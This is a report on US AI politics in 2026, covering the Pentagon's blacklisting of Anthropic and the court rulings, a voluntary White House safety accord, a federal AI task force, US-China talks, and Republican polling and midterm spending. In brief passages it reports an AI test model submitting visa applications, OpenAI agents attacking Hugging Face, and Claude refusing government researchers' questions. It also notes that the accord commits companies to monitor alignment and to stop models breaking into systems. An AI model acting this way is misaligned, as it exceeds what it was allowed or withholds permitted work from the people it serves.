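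Talks collapsed, and on 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the same day that nobody doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. On 3 March he formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court.

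Anthropic won the first case in August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. She found that the department had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated its free-speech rights, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that under the second statute, a 2018 procurement law, a company need not intend harm to count as a supply-chain risk. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's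 favour. The judges gave weight to two episodes. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had complained that a possible operation would breach its terms. A model that refused during a battle could lead to deaths. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Neomi Rao joined it, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Trump appointed both. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented because she thought the statute did require malice.

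The government's factual case was weaker than the ruling suggests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after officials installed it, and Anthropic had already fixed the refusals. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it, which is true of every company that sells AI to the Pentagon.

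Conservatives can defend either side. Voters elect a commander in chief, and a company that could veto military operations through its terms of service would hold power that nobody gave it. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did when it approved eight other technology companies for its classified systems by May, but a much weaker reason to ban unrelated commerce. Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan, objected at the time that the government may reject a supplier's terms but should not try to destroy the supplier for offering them.

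The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, among them Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan from Biden's administration, supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A think tank aligned with Trump took the Pentagon's side and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the threat from frontier models, as Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s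 Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

The quarrel has not hurt Anthropic's business much. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, up from $14 billion in February. The company went public on 19 November. The next morning Michael told CNBC that it was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, while its shares fell back towards their offer price. Bannon, who wants AI companies restrained, complained that the administration needed to tighten its messaging and that this was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC".

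### The accord of 29 September

Four days after the appeals court ruled, Anthropic's chief executive and five others signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The other companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let Commerce test its models, did not sign. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

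1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from getting into computer systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

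The audit and the board committee make Trump's accord more specific than the voluntary safety promises Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. But it has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company may choose who judges it and how. Public companies already have outside auditors and board committees for their accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress decided in 2002 that auditors also needed an inspector, partly because the companies they examined were paying them. The accord provides no inspector for its auditors, while the FRONTIER Act would at least license them.

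The signers also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. In September, Sacks and Hawley both accused the companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law. The White House has now encouraged the companies to meet but has not exempted them.

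On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed that by 31 December the companies would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Until those dates pass, outsiders have little evidence of whether the accord has changed anything inside the companies.

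### "Super intelligence"

On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This causes confusion because "superintelligence" already had a much narrower meaning. Under Trump's usage, Bernie Sanders's promised bill to ban superintelligence would apply to a chatbot that helps a child with homework. The order gave officials 60 days to propose a legal definition, and it leaves CAISI with a name that contains a discouraged term. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53 per cent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

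### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Clayton, a securities lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, leads it with Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former partner at Andreessen's firm. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Investors now share influence over AI policy with more people from other backgrounds than they did in 2025. In November Clayton also took charge of the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a new director, according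 to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026).

Trump said the Force would consult religious organisations, consumers and public interest groups as well as companies. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies had asked for something similar in January, when he told Mitchell that Kratsios should have a council of religious Americans to talk to. Toscano wanted a standing body, but the Force has promised only to hear from these groups.

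The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has 120 days from that date, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

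They did warn companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. None of the accord's four layers involves telling the government about an incident, so the Force is asking for more than the companies agreed to. Michael is building the system companies would use to report breaches and hacks. Anthropic would therefore report its mistakes to the official who calls it a risk to the country on television, and other companies have seen what happened to it. A company might be more candid with an office that does not also run the Pentagon's technology purchases.

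### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit that AI safeguards were necessary, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Only eleven days before the announcement, Trump had written that Xi would let nothing stand in AI's way.

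A warning channel is a modest measure. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles. A channel could still matter if an American company's agents attacked Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because Beijing would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. Trump could agree to the channel without giving up his argument about the race, since it does not slow either country. But it weakens the claim that China will never cooperate on AI safety.

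### Vance

Vance has tried harder than anyone else in the administration to belong to both sides. In March 2025 he told a conference of technology investors that he was "a proud member" of both the tech and populist tribes, and argued that companies should have innovated instead of relying on cheap labour. Two months later he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he worried less about lost jobs than about lonely young people turning to chatbots for company. Vance, a Catholic, also thought the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. He has since wavered over the moratorium, called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse, and compared their heads to Frankenstein. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September he praised the administration's preference for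 working with AI companies over regulating them.

Vance's attacks on the executives please populists but do not commit him to any rule that his party's technology donors would oppose. That helps him if he runs for president in 2028, when he would want both Thiel's money and the support of Bannon's listeners. The approach will be harder to sustain in a primary, where a rival such as Hawley could ask which limits on chatbots or driverless trucks he would sign.

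### Do these steps contradict Trump's denial?

The administration says that AI has problems, that companies are responsible for fixing them, and that the government can help without passing laws. The accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, an arrangement Trump describes as self-policing. Johnson says "hoax" referred only to imminent extinction. If so, a government can think talk of imminent extinction absurd and still prepare for AI-assisted hacking or bioweapons. The 3 December meeting followed the same pattern, with officials repeating their assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

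This explanation works for the dangers of people misusing AI, but less well for the clauses about models that act on their own. The accord commits companies to monitor alignment and to stop their models from breaking into systems, and the science advisers are to study whether companies can control what they build. These provisions address the first three steps of the argument that AI could escape human control. Trump denies that robots will take over, yet his task force has asked for a report on model control. These positions are consistent only if the early steps never lead to the later ones, and nobody in the administration has argued publicly that they can't.

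Every general measure he has taken since June has been voluntary, which is consistent with his refusal to slow the industry down. The two compulsory steps both applied to Anthropic. An export restriction covered foreigners' access to its models, and a blacklisting punished it for insisting on limits.

### After the midterms

The Republican defeat on 3 November has changed little so far. Two days later the Justice Department announced its own task force on super intelligence, to pursue foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters who tamper with American AI. It targets people who abuse the technology, not developers who lose control of it. The department's lawyers continued the case against Anthropic. The accord was still voluntary when officials met its signers in December.

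The pressure on the companies may change sooner than the policy. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate how technology companies have dealt with Trump, which would make closeness to him a liability. The signers' text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. When the task force's 120 days run out in February, Democrats will control the committees that could write such a law, but Trump could still veto it.

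## What do Republican voters think, and did AI matter in the 2026 elections?

Most Republican voters want the government to do more about AI than Trump does. The fullest breakdown by party is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In the second, which ran from 16 June to 19 July, researchers asked 1,320 adults, including 515 Republicans, whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 58 per cent said too little and 9 per cent too much, compared with 80 and 8 per cent of Democrats. The survey ended seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so the alarm in September cannot explain the result.

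### Where voters and leaders differ

General unease about AI hardly depends on party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, in a sample of 5,023. A year later, in late June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults the same question, which also let them answer that they were equally concerned and excited. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. The concerned share was 37 per cent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

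In the Annenberg surveys, 57 per cent of Republicans expect AI to harm children's safety online over the next ten years and 50 per cent expect it to harm employment, but 57 per cent expect it to help medical research. Ordinary Republicans therefore agree with Hawley about the main dangers and with Andreessen about the main benefit. Only 21 per cent said they worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats, though nearly a third of Republicans in the sample did not work.

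The argument for racing China persuades fewer voters than Republican politicians seem to assume. In a Fox News poll of registered voters (Balara 2025), 8 in 10 preferred careful development that manages AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans chose speed more often than Democrats, but most still chose caution. Only 4 per cent of Republicans told Annenberg that AI would have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China", while 40 per cent expected a negative one. That question is ambiguous, because respondents might consider fiercer competition bad without expecting America to lose.

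Republicans and Democrats differ more when pollsters ask whom they trust. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026, according to Axios (2026). In February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, which Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes as a reversal. Both changes fit a common pattern in which people trust institutions more when their own party runs the government or is friendly with the companies. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI, but only a minority in every party did.

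Trump has been far from his voters' opinion on data centres. Boudreaux (2026) reports in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* that on 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that Republicans on the House Science Committee promoted their investigation into possible foreign influence behind the opposition. By then most Republicans opposed having a data centre near them. Mike Johnson came closer to his party's voters when he spoke of "a sense of urgency to create guardrails", although he also warned against red tape.

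Republican voters who have a view on who should regulate AI agree more with Obernolte than with Fiefia. Annenberg asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Among Republicans, 47 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states and 37 per cent were unsure. A voter can want the federal government to lead and still object if it stops the states from acting while doing nothing itself. The moratorium would have done that, so these figures are weak evidence of support for it.

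### A change in four months

Annenberg's figures on data centres are unusually informative because 1,241 people answered both surveys, so researchers could compare each person's two answers. In an ordinary pair of polls, an apparent change may only mean that the second sample contained different people. Opposition to "the construction of new data centers in your area" rose by about 12 points across the whole sample, whichever way researchers measured it.

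Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39 to 54 per cent and support fell from 28 to 19. The survey's margin of error for a group of about 500 is 5 or 6 points, so the 15-point rise in opposition is very unlikely to be chance. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 5 points, which could be chance. Republicans seem to have turned against the buildings faster than they changed their minds about the technology.

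Republican candidates who changed course that summer and autumn were mostly following their own voters. Abbott, for example, ordered his audit of Texas data centres two weeks after the second survey ended.

### How wording moves the answer

Two polls taken six weeks apart gave very different impressions of which party voters trust on AI. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, according to The Washington Times (2026). Asked which party would handle AI better, voters could also answer "neither" or "about the same". Particle's *NBC Poll* reports that 20 per cent chose Republicans, 19 per cent Democrats, 33 per cent neither, and 24 per cent about the same.

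In April, Fox News reported that 51 per cent of 1,001 registered voters picked Democrats and 46 per cent picked Republicans when asked to choose between the two parties (*Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026). Among Republicans, 84 per cent picked their own party.

Many of the Fox respondents were probably naming the party they usually support, so the result may make Republicans look more loyal on AI than they are. In the NBC poll, only 20 per cent of all voters chose the Republican Party. Republicans and people who lean towards them are usually more than 40 per cent of registered voters, so no more than about half of them can have chosen it.

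A middle option may also explain why polls differ on Republican opposition to data centres. Gallup found in March that 63 per cent of Republicans were opposed, while Annenberg's survey from about the same weeks found 39 per cent. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a third of Republicans did.

Campaigners' polls need even more care, because the sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*, an opinion article in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, reports that the AI Policy Institute, which advocates tighter rules, found that 64 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. As reported, the question did not mention drawbacks, such as a delay in useful products. The Republican figure is more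 believable because it is fairly close to the 58 per cent Annenberg found on a different question.

The poll closest to the debate over superintelligence came from CNBC, which has no stake in the outcome. Fifty-two per cent of registered voters of all parties thought companies should pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32 per cent thought they should continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. A pause until Congress acts is much milder than the prohibition that Bannon and Beck endorsed.

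### The money

Two networks of super PACs, both funded largely by people in the AI industry, spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national set of rules. Its donors include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It works through a Republican committee, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big. Public First wants stricter rules and more room for the states. Brad Carson runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its Republican committee is Defending Our Values. Anthropic supplied about half of the $80 million that Public First Action, part of the Public First network, had raised by the summer, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

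NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First says it spent more than $63 million and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. CNBC's tally of federal filings up to 20 October is lower, at about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards. The totals probably differ because the filings CNBC counted cover only spending on particular candidates up to that date, while the networks also pay for other things.

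Leading the Future did very well in Republican primaries. It helped Laurie Buckhout win in North Carolina and spent $1.4 million on four Texans, all of whom won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It then pledged $1.5 million for House candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. In May it promised $2 million for Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, and $750,000 for two House candidates, including Jay Obernolte, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026).

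These victories are weak evidence of what Republican primary voters think of AI. Trump had already endorsed all three Senate candidates and two of the three House candidates, and most of the seats were safe. The advertisements rarely mentioned AI, and the same was true of those from Public First's side. One for Celeste Maloy of Utah, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), promised only that she "will never let you down". In Montana, Al Olszewski lost his primary by 30 points after his opponent, Aaron Flint, benefited from $877,000 in advertisements. The money may have mattered, but the margin suggests that Flint would have won without it.

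The biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in New York. Think Big spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First's side spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost by 4 points. The attack led OpenAI's employees to protest and Brockman to withdraw a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

Both networks mostly avoided contested races in the autumn. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, which found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. They did less well where they took risks, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading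 The Future'*.

| Republican candidate | AI-linked spending | Result on 3 November | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, senator, South Carolina | $4.8m in support, from American Mission and an allied committee | Lost | UA.News |
| Aaron Flint, House, Montana | Over $500,000 in support from American Mission; over $1m against from Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group | Lost | Daily Caller News Foundation |
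| Laurie Buckhout, House, North Carolina | Over $500,000 in support from American Mission | Lost | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| Scott Singer, House, Florida | $857,000 in support and $740,000 against a primary rival, from Defending Our Values | Lost | UA.News |
| Byron Donalds, governor, Florida | Over $2m in support from Leading the Future | Won | NDTV Profit |

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future's total mostly reflects how many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Donalds's victory may not help his backers, since he endorsed state AI regulation after they had paid for his advertisements.

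### The results for Republicans

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will have a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to the 1 December count by Lau and colleagues. Reports from the day after the election give lower Democratic totals because dozens of races were undecided. El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026), for instance, lists 231 House seats and 54 Senate seats for Democrats. The later Senate count means that Democrats won the two races still open that morning, in Alaska and in Mississippi, where Leading the Future had backed Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith.

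Republicans who changed their minds late about data centres did badly. Abbott lost, as did Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, who was running for the Senate. In Ohio, Husted lost his Senate seat and Ramaswamy lost the race for governor. Opponents could remind voters of their earlier positions, and Gina Hinojosa said Abbott's pause was "in name only".

Republicans with a record of wariness about AI didn't always win. Mike Rogers, who had called for slower AI development, lost the Michigan Senate race to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence. Marsha Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee, but a Republican would probably have won there anyway.

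One campaign targeted the moratorium directly, spending $4 million against four House Republicans who had supported it. Democrats won at least three of those seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rebecca Cooke won Derrick Van Orden's seat in Wisconsin and Paige Cognetti won Rob Bresnahan's in Pennsylvania after both had campaigned against data centres. William Lawrence, who won Tom Barrett's seat in Michigan, had called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. But nearly every House Republican had voted for the bill that contained the moratorium, including those who kept their seats, so that vote cannot explain why some of them lost.

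AI's effect is also hard to separate from the national swing. Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, Republican technology consultant Evan Swarztrauber named the Iran war and its effects at home as voters' main concerns, and thought the party's association with "unconstrained Big Tech" had not helped. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and her colleagues that "beat China" did not resonate where the party needed it to.

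### What the exit polls can and cannot prove

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in NBC News' exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Campaigners have quoted the combined 56 per cent ever since. Seventy-six per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

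The 56 per cent figure doesn't mean that AI decided 56 per cent of votes. A voter can call any number of issues major, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and one afraid of superintelligence could give the same answer. And it measured importance without asking which party the issue helped, so a Republican who thinks America must win the AI race could have called it crucial.

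Voters also tend to find reasons for a choice after making it. Someone who chose the Democrat in the spring because of the war, then saw months of advertisements about data centres, might well say in November that data centres were a major factor. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know how people would have voted if the issue had never come up, and an exit poll can't show that because it interviews each voter only once.

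CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in the network's exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of those opponents voted Republican anyway. This should make Democrats cautious about relying on the issue to win Republican votes.

The best attempt to isolate the effect of opposition to data centres on voting is an August survey of 1,000 adults by academic researchers, reported in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). It found that 52 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats opposed data centres in their communities. Among opponents of all parties, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Much of that gap exists because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres. But opponents were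 still more likely to favour Democrats than other people with the same party, ideology and demographic characteristics.

That is better evidence than the exit poll, though the article's title overstates what the survey can show. Republicans of the same age and ideology may still differ in their opinion of Trump, and those who have soured on him may be more likely to dislike both his candidates and the data centres he promotes. The survey also measured voting intentions in August and did not track how the same people later voted. A small shift among Republicans and independents could still have mattered in close races, but nobody has shown how many races it decided.

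### The local ballot measures

The local ballot measures are clearer evidence on a narrower question, because voters were deciding only about data centres. On 3 November voters in 10 states considered 41 such measures and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives Ballotpedia's tally for the whole year, in which voters had favoured limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided by then.

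Few of these measures were outright bans. Many in the Midwest capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which would stop a large AI campus but allow a small facility. Others required public hearings or a popular vote before approval, and a Maine town adopted a 180-day pause. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the results are less national than the total suggests. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised.

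Even so, winning 40 of 41 would be difficult without many Republican votes, and polls found wide Republican opposition to local data centres. Cato's analyst supports building data centres but accepts that communities are entitled to refuse them, and objects only when Bernie Sanders cites those refusals as a reason for a national ban.
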